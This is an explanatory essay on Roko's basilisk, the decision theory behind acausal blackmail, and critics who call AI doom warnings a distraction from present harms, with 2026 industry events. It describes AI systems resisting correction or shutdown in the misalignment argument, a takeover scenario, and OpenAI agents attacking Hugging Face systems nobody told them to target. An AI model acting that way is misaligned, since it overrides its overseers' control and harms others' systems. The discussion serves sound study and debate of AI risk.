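# The case that AI doom scenarios such as Roko's basilisk cause needless anxiety and distract from present harms

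## Roko's basilisk and the critics of AI doom warnings

Some AI researchers and philosophers warn that a future AI system could kill everyone. Critics reply that such warnings frighten people needlessly and distract from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance, job loss and harmful chatbot advice. Many add that the alarm is premature, and that safeguards and gradual development make a catastrophe unlikely. Some critics begin with the best-known of the frightening scenarios, a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. The essay *Roko’s Moral Life*, for example, starts with the basilisk, moves on to warnings about rogue AI in general, and ends with a plea to deal with present harms.

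### The thought experiment

Roko Mijic posted the idea now known as Roko's basilisk on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Mijic imagined an otherwise benevolent superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains, that would punish anyone who knew it might one day exist and did not work to create it. The AI could not act on the past, but a person in 2010 who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to start helping at once, so the threat would influence people before the AI existed. This is called acausal blackmail, a threat that should work because the victim can predict the blackmailer's behaviour, although the two never interact. Mijic based it on Yudkowsky's ideas in decision theory, the study of rational choice, which hold that two agents who know how the other reasons can cooperate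 without communicating. Because the AI would punish only people who knew it might exist, reading the post exposes the reader to the threat, so the idea is named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that destroys its enemies with its stare.

Yudkowsky rejected the argument, arguing that an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. He still deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for five years because he worried that readers might obsess over the idea, or that some variant of it might work. A working variant would be an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger wrote in 2015 that Mijic had offered the scenario as a reason not to build such an AI.

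### The ordinary warning

Most people who warn about AI have a plainer worry than Roko's basilisk. They fear misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in five steps. First, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, much as King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Second, whatever an AI's final goal is, it will be served by intermediate goals such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping the final goal unchanged, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Third, an AI that can improve its own abilities may quickly pass human intelligence, since each improvement makes the next one easier. Fourth, when people notice that it is doing the wrong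 thing and try to correct it or shut it down, it resists, because it cannot reach its goal if it stops running. Fifth, if by then it plans and persuades far better than people do, they cannot regain control.

None of the five steps in that chain involves blackmail. The danger falls on everyone alike, including people who have never heard of it, and the AI has no interest in who helped to build it. Refuting the basilisk therefore does not weaken the ordinary warning, and accepting the five steps does not by itself give anyone reason to fear punishment for failing to help build the AI.

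Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to disaster that needs no superintelligence, in which people misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or cause an accident with it. They also complain that both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Most people in this dispute use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction, but in the philosophical literature it also includes the risk that humanity permanently loses its prospects, for example through a collapse or a dystopia from which it never recovers.

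### The criticism up to 2024

Warnings of this kind reached a wide public in 2014 through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's remarks to the press. That year the online magazine Slate ran an article that called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Many people who built AI systems were unconcerned. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the worry was premature, and in 2015 he compared fear of evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, who studies technology and society, argued instead in the New York Times in 2016 that the hand-wringing over superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination by systems already in use.

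The argument intensified in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, then published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the major AI companies signed it, along with hundreds of others, including academics and politicians.

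The journal *Nature* answered with an editorial. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editorial also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and exclude others. In June, Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for work on the harms of language models, made a similar charge at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. She called the extinction narrative a diversion by the same people who had invested heavily in AI companies, and doubted the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI to warning of it. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on undisputed problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy.

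All of these are versions of the distraction claim, which holds that talk of existential risk reduces the attention, money or lawmaking devoted to present harms. For years critics made this claim mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and posts. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that set out the criticism rigorously, so they rebuilt the arguments premise by premise. Their versions are tidier than anything a particular critic said. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That affiliation is relevant when the paper finds a critics' argument weak.

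### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. In seven posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they express more fear in private than to the press. He hoped American laboratories would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate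 to withstand the pressure on it, but not fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His post drew about 37 million views. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported it alongside a post by his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore such people, since they see models that the public does not, but conceded that outsiders cannot validate warnings this vague.

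Coxon reported what his colleagues think could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own probability for a period ending in 2036. Neither post contains an argument for the conclusion, and much of the later criticism focused on this omission.

The company heads joined in on Saturday 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in the morning calling for slower development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a group of AI agents from OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, among them those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could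 take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, and to verify it.

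Anthropic committed to the first step, and Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that OpenAI had done the same. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models, rather than halt, but take the time to make them safe.

By the evening three rivals had endorsed the essay, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that Amodei was right, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the appeal had been a bid for rules that favour them, or an election-season manoeuvre.

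Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, had answered Coxon two days before the essay. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted him as a witness to what people at the two companies believe, but disputed that those people have expertise in anything beyond the technology. He argued that even if a superintelligence existed and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every human, and he had never seen anyone do so carefully. He also held that a decade of "Doomer" talk had, on balance, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each warning.

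Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of existential risk is a highly convenient way for tech executives to avoid the known harms of their products, whether or not they believe it. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The timing does not show that anyone planned it, and it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Her argument about convenience still holds, because it does not depend on the executives being insincere.

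The science writer Philip Ball replied on the same day, 14 September, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). He thought that Coxon and Hubinger had spoken in good faith, but blamed journalists for not asking how Hubinger had arrived at his number. He wanted urgent legislation against fraud, sexual imagery of children, breach of copyright and deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people). He cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who had warned that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also objected to how people described the Hugging Face attack. Saying that a model had "gone rogue" shifts blame from a company to its product, when OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and its engineers had left the model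 a route to the internet.

In October, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate for years, and that the real counter-argument is about framing and has little to do with probabilities. That may be fair as media criticism, but it doesn't change the probability of AI doom. Hinton had told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that a figure above 10% was "not unreasonable".

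### Who the critics are

These critics share a vocabulary, and they want quite different things.

The largest group in the recent debate studies present harms. Besides Gebru, it includes Joy Buolamwini, whose book *Unmasking AI* (2023) criticises the focus on existential risk, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *Roko's Moral Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that speculation about AI risk "sucks up the oxygen" and can divert resources from pressing problems. People in this group tend to want more control over AI companies through audits, liability and enforcement. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute belongs to this group too, but she also disputes the warning itself. She told El País in 2024 that the extinction claim was very unlikely and speculative, and that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.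 That prediction needs its own support, separate from any argument about priorities.

David Thorstad, the best known of the sceptical philosophers, doubts that the case for large existential risk from AI is strong enough to justify the weight people give it. He also argues that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In a 2024 post that Swoboda and colleagues summarise, he argued that companies use such talk to look safety-minded, that politicians use it to cover their failure to deal with present problems, and that it can worsen international tension by feeding an arms race.

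Some critics come from the industry. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, said while president of global affairs at Meta that current problems deserved full attention, and he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover and called regulation of AI research counterproductive. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, criticised the attention to doomsday scenarios at the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023. They worry that fear will produce rules that delay a useful technology. Sacks adds that a slowdown would let China catch up.

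Gebru and Clegg both ask for less talk of extinction, but their agreement is limited because Gebru distrusts the companies and Clegg spoke for one. A law that forced companies to test their products for bias would please the researchers on present harms and might well alarm the industry figures. Some critics of the companies do not reject the warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objected to letting the industry police itself, and especially to trusting a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

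### Five claims

Between them, the critics make five claims: that fear of AI doom is groundless, that it hurts people, that it distracts from present harms, that it is premature, and that safeguards with gradual development lower the danger. A person can accept any of these without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

Whether the fear is groundless depends on the arguments behind it. The basilisk argument depends on whether a threat from an AI that does not exist could give anyone a reason to act. The ordinary warning depends on the five steps, and on the gap Marcus points to between a hostile superintelligence and human extinction. *Roko's Moral Life* treats both as forms of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should govern what people do. That description fits the basilisk well but not Hubinger's warning, because he claims a chance of more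 than one in ten, which is high enough to take seriously even if the loss is finite. Assessing his warning therefore requires examining where that number comes from.

Analyzing arguments cannot settle the second claim, because it is about people's minds. Case reports can show that somebody lost sleep, or worse, over the basilisk or over extinction, but not how common this is. Surveys can measure how many people have AI anxiety, meaning fear or worry about AI. But AI anxiety is not a diagnosis, different questionnaires measure it in different ways, and a person who scores high may be worried about a job rather than extinction. To learn whether warnings cause distress, researchers have to show them to some people and not to others. Even then, whether the distress is needless depends on the first claim, since fear of a real danger may be the right response and may lead people to do something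 useful.

The distraction claim is the hardest of the five to check because it requires a comparison with a world in which people talked less about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues break it into four parts: that such talk raises investment and hype, puts executives in charge of the policy debate, lets companies frame the issue around the future, and turns legislators towards future systems. Each part needs evidence that the effect occurred, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that present harms received less attention or money as a result. Investment in generative AI, for instance, rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings multiplied, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both. Those figures alone could not support Marcus's view of investors, which would need further evidence, such as a record of what the investors were responding to. Experiments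 can test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or fraud, and budgets, laws and news coverage can show where money and attention went.

The charge that the warnings are premature is about timing, so the relevant evidence includes forecasts, the record of earlier forecasts, and the measured pace of progress. The charge has some unexpected support from Amodei, who writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and people could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks the time has now come. Marcus grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. Much of their disagreement is about when it will arrive and how far ahead people should start preparing.

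The last claim is that the danger shrinks if developers go step by step and protect their systems. Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, including training, filters, monitoring, testing before release and law. Checkpoints are stages in development at which people could notice a danger and intervene. If there are many checkpoints, a disaster requires many failures in a row, which critics cite as a reason for calm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build their systems and how societies govern them. But he concludes that people should act. The critics' argument is also weaker if some of the safeguards that keep the danger low exist because people were alarmed, since that alarm was then not needless. Direct evidence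 on the claim includes how safeguards have held up in tests and in real incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and whether the people in charge stopped when they had reason to at a checkpoint.

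## Does the basilisk's threat make sense?

Roko's basilisk rests on the unusual premise that an AI that does not yet exist could give people today a reason to act. The premise grew out of a real problem in decision theory that was originally about cooperation rather than threats.

### Cooperation without contact

The problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

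| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $10 each | First gets $0, second gets $15 |
| **First player defects** | First gets $15, second gets $0 | $1 each |

The first player gets more by defecting whatever the second does, receiving $15 instead of $10 if the second cooperates and $1 instead of $0 if the second defects. The second player can reason the same way, so both defect and get $1 each, although they could have had $10 each by cooperating. Defecting is the right choice under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, because an agent should choose the act that will cause the best outcome, and neither player's choice causes the other's.

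Now suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first, sitting in a sealed room with the same information. Because the copies reason identically, they make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting. Some rival theories treat the decision as the output of a procedure that both players are running, so one player's choice settles the choice for both. These include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which picks the best overall policy instead of the best single act. Under these theories, the copies cooperate without communicating.

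The players have to be close copies of each other, though not perfect ones. Say their moves match with probability *r* because they reason alike. Cooperating then earns 10*r* dollars on average and defecting earns *r* + 15(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better only if *r* is above 0.625. The match also has to come from the shared reasoning. If the second player cooperates out of habit, they will do so whatever the first player decides.

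### From cooperation to a threat

The same reasoning applies even if the two players choose, or live, at different times. Suppose that in a hundred years someone will run a program that rewards a woman living today if she leaves it money and punishes her if she doesn't. If she can read the program now and is certain that someone will run it, she has a reason to leave the money.

She can also read how the program makes decisions. If it follows causal decision theory, it will not use any resources to punish her, because by then punishment can't change whether the money is there, so she can safely ignore the threat. The threat therefore works only if the future agent follows one of the rival theories.

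Mijic applied this idea to a design that Yudkowsky had proposed, a superintelligence that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, reproduces the central passage of the deleted post in its article *Roko's basilisk*. The reasoning goes like this:

1. More than 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could save many of them. By its own values, it should exist as early as possible.
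2. People who know about existential risk can bring that day forward by donating money.
3. They would donate more if they expected the AI to punish those who held back.
4. An AI that follows a rival theory would count those extra donations as a benefit of being the kind of AI that punishes, although the donations lie in its past.
5. So it would punish the people who held back, or simulated copies of them if they had died.

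Mijic wrote that the AI might punish every informed donor who gave less than all of their disposable income, and called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He suspected that people who had thought about the threat were in more danger than others. He suggested that donors could escape by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to give away the winnings, since some version of the buyer wins under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

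He concluded, though, that an AI meant to embody human values would torture people who had tried to help it but had not given enough, so its makers should give it a different goal, one that ruled out such incentives. A commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the laboratory than a donation. Mijic agreed and said he was on the mob's side. Popular retellings usually leave this out and present the threat as a reason to help build the AI, and people tend to fear that version.

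### Why the AI would rather bluff

Yudkowsky set out his objections in a Reddit comment of 4 August 2014. The LessWrong moderator Raemon reprinted it in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an essay for people frightened of the idea. Yudkowsky first objected that punishing people would use up the AI's resources and gain it nothing. He did not think this was enough on its own, since the theories that let copies cooperate also cast doubt on this objection. He added that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and the AI never had to carry it out.

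A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *B* be the value of a person's help to the AI and *k* the cost of punishing someone who does not help. Let *h*₁ be the chance that the person helps if the AI really is a punisher, and *h*₀ the chance if it is only bluffing. Being a real punisher is worth it only if

(*h*₁ − *h*₀)*B* > (1 − *h*₁)*k*.

A person today cannot tell a future AI that will punish from one that is bluffing, so *h*₁ and *h*₀ are equal and the left side is zero. Punishing people would then only waste resources, however much the AI would have benefited from their help.

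One reader of Raemon's essay asked why the AI would not punish people anyway, if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. According to the inequality, if *B* is enormous and *k* is trivial, a tiny gap between *h*₁ and *h*₀ is enough to make punishment worthwhile for the AI, but the gap has to be positive. It can only come from people who can tell a punisher from a bluffer. Somebody who did detect a future torturer might well join Mijic's mob, which would make the gap negative.

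Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed by the basilisk, even if they were trying to be. Raemon similarly argues that a person vaguely imagining a future AI is not simulating it in the detail that a conditional deal requires.

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, a user who feared the basilisk gave a good reply to this. The user argued that a person only has to understand the part of a superintelligence's mind that decides whether to punish, and that a few sentences describe that part. But those sentences describe an argument for punishing. Whether the AI acts on the argument depends on the rest of its mind, including whether it notices that it could save the resources punishment would use. The copies in the prisoner's dilemma can rely on each other because both run the same procedure, whereas a person who works out what an AI ought to conclude has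 run only their own procedure.

RationalWiki's article raises a separate problem with punishing people who die before the AI exists. The AI would have to reconstruct them from information that has mostly vanished, and it would be punishing a copy. Someone who does not regard a copy as themselves might pity it, but would have no selfish reason to obey the AI.

### Refusing to pay

The theories that make acausal blackmail conceivable also supply a defence against it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, presents a successor to timeless decision theory and tests it on a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer who can predict an agent's behaviour sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if the agent would pay. An agent who follows causal decision theory pays once the letter arrives, because paying costs less than the threatened damage, and the blackmailer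 sends the letter because he foresees this.

Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, considers what happens if her way of deciding leads her to pay or to refuse. She loses $1,000 if she is the kind of agent who pays, but the letter never comes if she is the kind who refuses. So she refuses, and the blackmailer leaves her alone. Fiona is supposed to be holding the letter while she reasons, so she may seem to be ignoring evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent who would give in at that point is a tempting target and will receive more such letters.

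Some reasoners cannot reach this policy on their own. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who predicts an AI's behavior by examining its original program. If the AI rewrote itself to refuse all such demands, a copy inside the blackmailer's prediction would do the same, and the blackmail would stop. But causal decision theory treats the two choices as unconnected, so it does not recommend the rewrite, and the AI remains open to exploitation.

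A person who reasons causally and believes in the basilisk is exposed in a similar way, because for them, helping now would cause the AI to spare them later. But people are not bound to one decision theory, and anyone can decide to ignore such threats. Those who are already frightened often worry that they decided too late or that their resolve would break, and RationalWiki has a decent answer to this. If the AI can predict them accurately, it will see whether they help, and if they don't, the threat has failed. If it cannot, the punishment does not depend on their behaviour and so cannot influence it.

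This argument falls short of a proof. Nobody has worked out a complete theory of when a rational agent should refuse, and a blackmailer might try to commit itself first to punishing refusers whatever happens. But the argument does show that accepting Yudkowsky's kind of decision theory does not commit anyone to obeying the basilisk, and if anything it favors refusing.

### Rival AIs

Even if all these objections fail and some future AI might punish people who did not help it, helping is not necessarily wise, because a different AI might punish those who helped.

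Let *p* be the chance that a person falls into the hands of an AI that punishes non-helpers, and *q* the chance of an AI that punishes helpers. Let *L* be the loss from being punished and *c* the cost of helping. Someone who helps expects to lose *c* + *qL*. Someone who does not help expects to lose *pL*. Helping is better only if *c* + *qL* is smaller than *pL*, which means

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

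Here are some invented numbers, with the loss set at 1,000,000 and the cost of helping at 1,000.

| *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*L* | Is it better to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 10,000 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.95% | 500 | No, the benefit is smaller than the cost |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | No, the two risks cancel |
| 1% | 1.1% | −1,000 | No, helping would do harm even if it were free |

People who describe the basilisk usually assume implicitly that *q* is zero, as in the top row. With these figures, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between *p* and *q* is enough to change the answer, and nobody can estimate either one nearly that precisely.

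Making the punishment worse doesn't in itself strengthen the case for helping the basilisk. If *L* rises to a billion, the burden of helping hardly matters, and the choice depends almost entirely on whether *p* or *q* is larger. A worse punishment strengthens the case for helping if *p* is larger, but the case against it by just as much if *q* is larger.

Several imaginable AIs would contribute to *q*. Two possible AIs might compete for the same future, and each would want to deter people from helping the other. An AI might hate its own existence and blame its makers, as the computer does in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. A benevolent AI might discourage people from giving in to threats, although it would hardly need torture for that. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that such an AI could undo anything people had done out of fear of blackmail. The basilisk would then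 gain nothing from the help it extorted. None of these AIs is likely, but the basilisk is an equally specific guess about an equally unfamiliar mind, and no observation so far favours it over the others.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Pascal used his wager to argue for living as a Christian. The standard reply, the many-gods objection, is that another god might punish exactly the people who believed out of calculation. The rival-AI objection has the same structure. According to RationalWiki, Mijic himself drew the comparison in 2020 and accepted that his scenario fails for the same reason. The journal article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* also draws the comparison, and discusses thought experiments of this type as a form of implicit religion.

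The comparison is imperfect because the basilisk's punishment could be finite and the AI, unlike a god, would be a physical thing that people might build.

Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007, fits the finite case better. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay double tomorrow. Pascal doubts he will. The mugger then offers a 2,000-fold return, which would make the deal worth taking even if there were only one chance in 1,000 that he is honest. Pascal replies that such a large repayment is even less likely, but the mugger keeps raising the reward faster than Pascal lowers the probability. Pascal finally hands over the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

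Philosophers disagree about where Pascal goes wrong. Some say there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Others say that the probability of the mugger keeping his promise should fall at least as fast as the size of the promise grows. Answering the basilisk doesn't require settling that dispute. Pascal also overlooks the possibility that the mugger might be a malevolent magician who tortures anyone gullible enough to pay. Given that possibility, raising the stakes no longer settles whether Pascal should pay.

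### The frightened person's replies

The user in the 2026 discussion knew most of these objections and thought none was conclusive. Two of the replies deserve a proper answer.

The first is that *p* is larger than *q*. The user argued that almost any AI with goals would want to exist, so an AI that punishes people for not helping is more natural than one that punishes them for helping. The simple basilisk is also by far the best known, which makes it an obvious point for humans and AIs to converge on.

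The claim that AIs would want to exist has some merit, since staying in operation serves almost any goal, a point also made in ordinary warnings about AI. But an AI could want to exist without being willing to torture people for it, and the argument about bluffing applies to every AI that wants to exist. The wish to exist also raises *q* along with *p*, because rival AIs want to exist just as much, and whatever makes one AI more likely makes its rivals less likely. The basilisk's fame is evidence about what humans have read, but it provides very little evidence about which AI someone will build or what that AI will do.

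The user also answered the point about rivals, suggesting that agents clever enough to bargain acausally could agree to threaten humans jointly. But they might equally agree to forbid extortion. Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal Normalcy* that such agents would be dealing with a whole society of others and would tend to settle on widely acceptable norms. The user worried that these norms might protect only superintelligences, much as humans leave animals out of their own agreements. Nobody knows enough to rule that out, and Raemon, who finds Critch's picture helpful, calls the topic unsettled. Still, the user's reply assumes much more than a simple threat by a simple AI, because it needs a coalition of superintelligences that agree to extort humans and choose to use resources on punishing people who could not have told whether they were bluffing.

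The second reply is that a small chance is still worth acting on. The user said it would be foolish to be complacent even if the risk of torture were 1% rather than 50%.

That would be reasonable if helping removed the risk. But the 1% is a value for *p*, and the decision depends on how much difference helping makes. The user put that difference above one in 1,000, and perhaps above one in 100. Another participant, considering the steps by which an AI might come to resurrect and torture a particular person, guessed about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. The central values of the two guesses differ by a factor of at least ten million, and neither person had data that could narrow the gap. With so little evidence, it makes more sense to admit that we don't know whether helping raises or lowers the risk than to act on the more alarming guess.

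Helping the basilisk can also do far more harm than the loss of a donation. The user concluded that a rational person in this position would speed up AI development, and that someone working on AI alignment might consider resigning. If the ordinary warning about AI is even partly right, both steps make a real catastrophe more likely, which would harm everyone, including the person who took them.

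Both replies rest on a demand for a single argument that rules the basilisk out completely. No such argument exists, but none exists against the AI that punishes helpers either, so a person who obeyed every threat that nobody could disprove would have to obey contradictory ones. The objections don't have to be certain to make the basilisk a bad guide to action, because each applies to a different step in the threat, and the threat fails if any one of them is right.

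### The ordinary argument about misaligned AI

These objections do not apply to the ordinary warning about misaligned AI. A basilisk loses resources by carrying out its threat, so it has a reason to bluff. A misaligned AI that resists shutdown or takes over computers gains something it can use, so it has no reason to hold back once it can succeed. Refusing to be intimidated gives no protection against such an AI, because it is not trying to influence anyone through prediction. The warning also does not require anyone to understand the AI's mind in detail. Humans' inability to model a superintelligence makes acausal blackmail less of a concern, but it is a reason to worry about losing control of one.

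The rival-AI objection has less force here too. If instrumental convergence holds, AIs with very different goals would be dangerous in much the same way, so these possibilities add to the risk instead of cancelling out. There is no comparable group of AIs that would kill people *because* they had taken precautions. Some precautions could still backfire, for example if safety research also made AI more capable, but people can gather evidence about such effects.

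In a comment under the essay, Raemon dismisses acausal extortion but says AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century. He admits that the two arguments probably look equally bewildering to a newcomer. That may be part of why critics treat them as the same.

None of this shows that the ordinary argument is sound. An AI may turn out not to have dangerous goals, or people may be able to stop it, and the gap Marcus pointed to remains. The basilisk's failure also does not show that acausal threats will never matter. A commenter on Raemon's essay accepted that they probably do not work on humans, but worried that the reasons for thinking so may no longer hold once AI has been developed. Two AIs might be able to model each other well enough for such threats to work. An AI acting on people's behalf would then need a sound policy on blackmail, and the unfinished work in decision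 theory would have a practical use.

The episode does give critics one fair point about method. In the wider debate about existential risk, some people argue that even a 1% chance of such a great loss justifies concern. Thorstad objects that a claim that looks implausible at the outset needs substantial evidence before anyone assigns it even 1%. The frightened user's estimate lacks that evidence, and so does Hubinger's much larger one as he published it.

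## Case reports of people frightened by the basilisk and by AI doom

The first person known to have been frightened by Roko's basilisk appears in Mijic's own post. To show that such a threat could move people, Mijic wrote that it had severely worried one person at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, "to the point of having terrible nightmares". The person wished to remain anonymous. Mijic later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

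### The reaction and the ban

Yudkowsky replied on 24 July 2010, the day after the post went up. He called Mijic an idiot and told him, partly in capitals, that people should not think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He said he was banning the post to spare people horrible nightmares and to avoid giving a future superintelligence a reason to carry out its blackmail. He added that anyone foolish enough to dwell on the idea probably didn't know enough to give a superintelligence that reason.

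In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a different explanation on Reddit. He called his outburst foolish and said he had never thought Mijic's scenario was correct. He had been shocked that Mijic, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, promptly published it. Yudkowsky also feared that somebody might repair the argument and saw no benefit to readers in it, so he thought its plausibility hardly mattered.

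The two explanations are compatible, since Yudkowsky already doubted in his 2010 reply that the blackmail could work. But he also wrote that year that Mijic had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do extremely evil things. Anyone who saw the forum's founder write that, and then saw the whole discussion disappear, had some reason to think the danger was real.

A few months later an anonymous editor drew that conclusion on RationalWiki, mocking LessWrong for censoring an idea as too horrible to read. The passage grew into a separate article. Because LessWrong's users could not discuss the subject there, the main account of the episode for several years came from a website hostile to them. The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in 2014, the singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video in 2015, and in 2018 Elon Musk contacted her after thinking of the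 same pun. Many people have therefore met the idea as a joke, and there is no sign that most of them were frightened by it.

### From one person to several

A 2014 Slate article gave a more dramatic account, reporting that Yudkowsky said Mijic had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Critics of AI doom have repeated the claim. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, for example, is an essay that repeats it and treats the basilisk as a sign of the powers believers attribute to superintelligence.

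The surviving text from 2010 mentions only one frightened person, in a report from Mijic. Yudkowsky's reply mentions nightmares only as something he hoped to prevent. He may have written more elsewhere, so the larger number could be right, but the sentence in Slate does not identify anybody or describe what a breakdown involved.

In his 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger disputed the press version of the story. He noted that anyone with a few points on the forum could publish there, and that other commenters promptly rejected Mijic's argument. He thought the picture of a community in fear came from outsiders trying to reconstruct a deleted discussion, and he put much of the blame on the ban. He also complained that websites, each relying on the last, described the basilisk as an argument people use to extract donations but never cited anyone who had used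 it that way.

Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and found it funny that people who claimed to know all about the victims didn't know any. Bensinger, as Yudkowsky's colleague, had a reason to play the episode down, and RationalWiki had a reason to play it up. Despite the difference in tone, their accounts are similar. *Roko's basilisk*, the RationalWiki article, says that "some people" take the argument quite seriously, mainly on LessWrong, which is compatible with Gwern's "only a few". The evidence supports the claim that a handful of people were frightened, but not that there was a panic.

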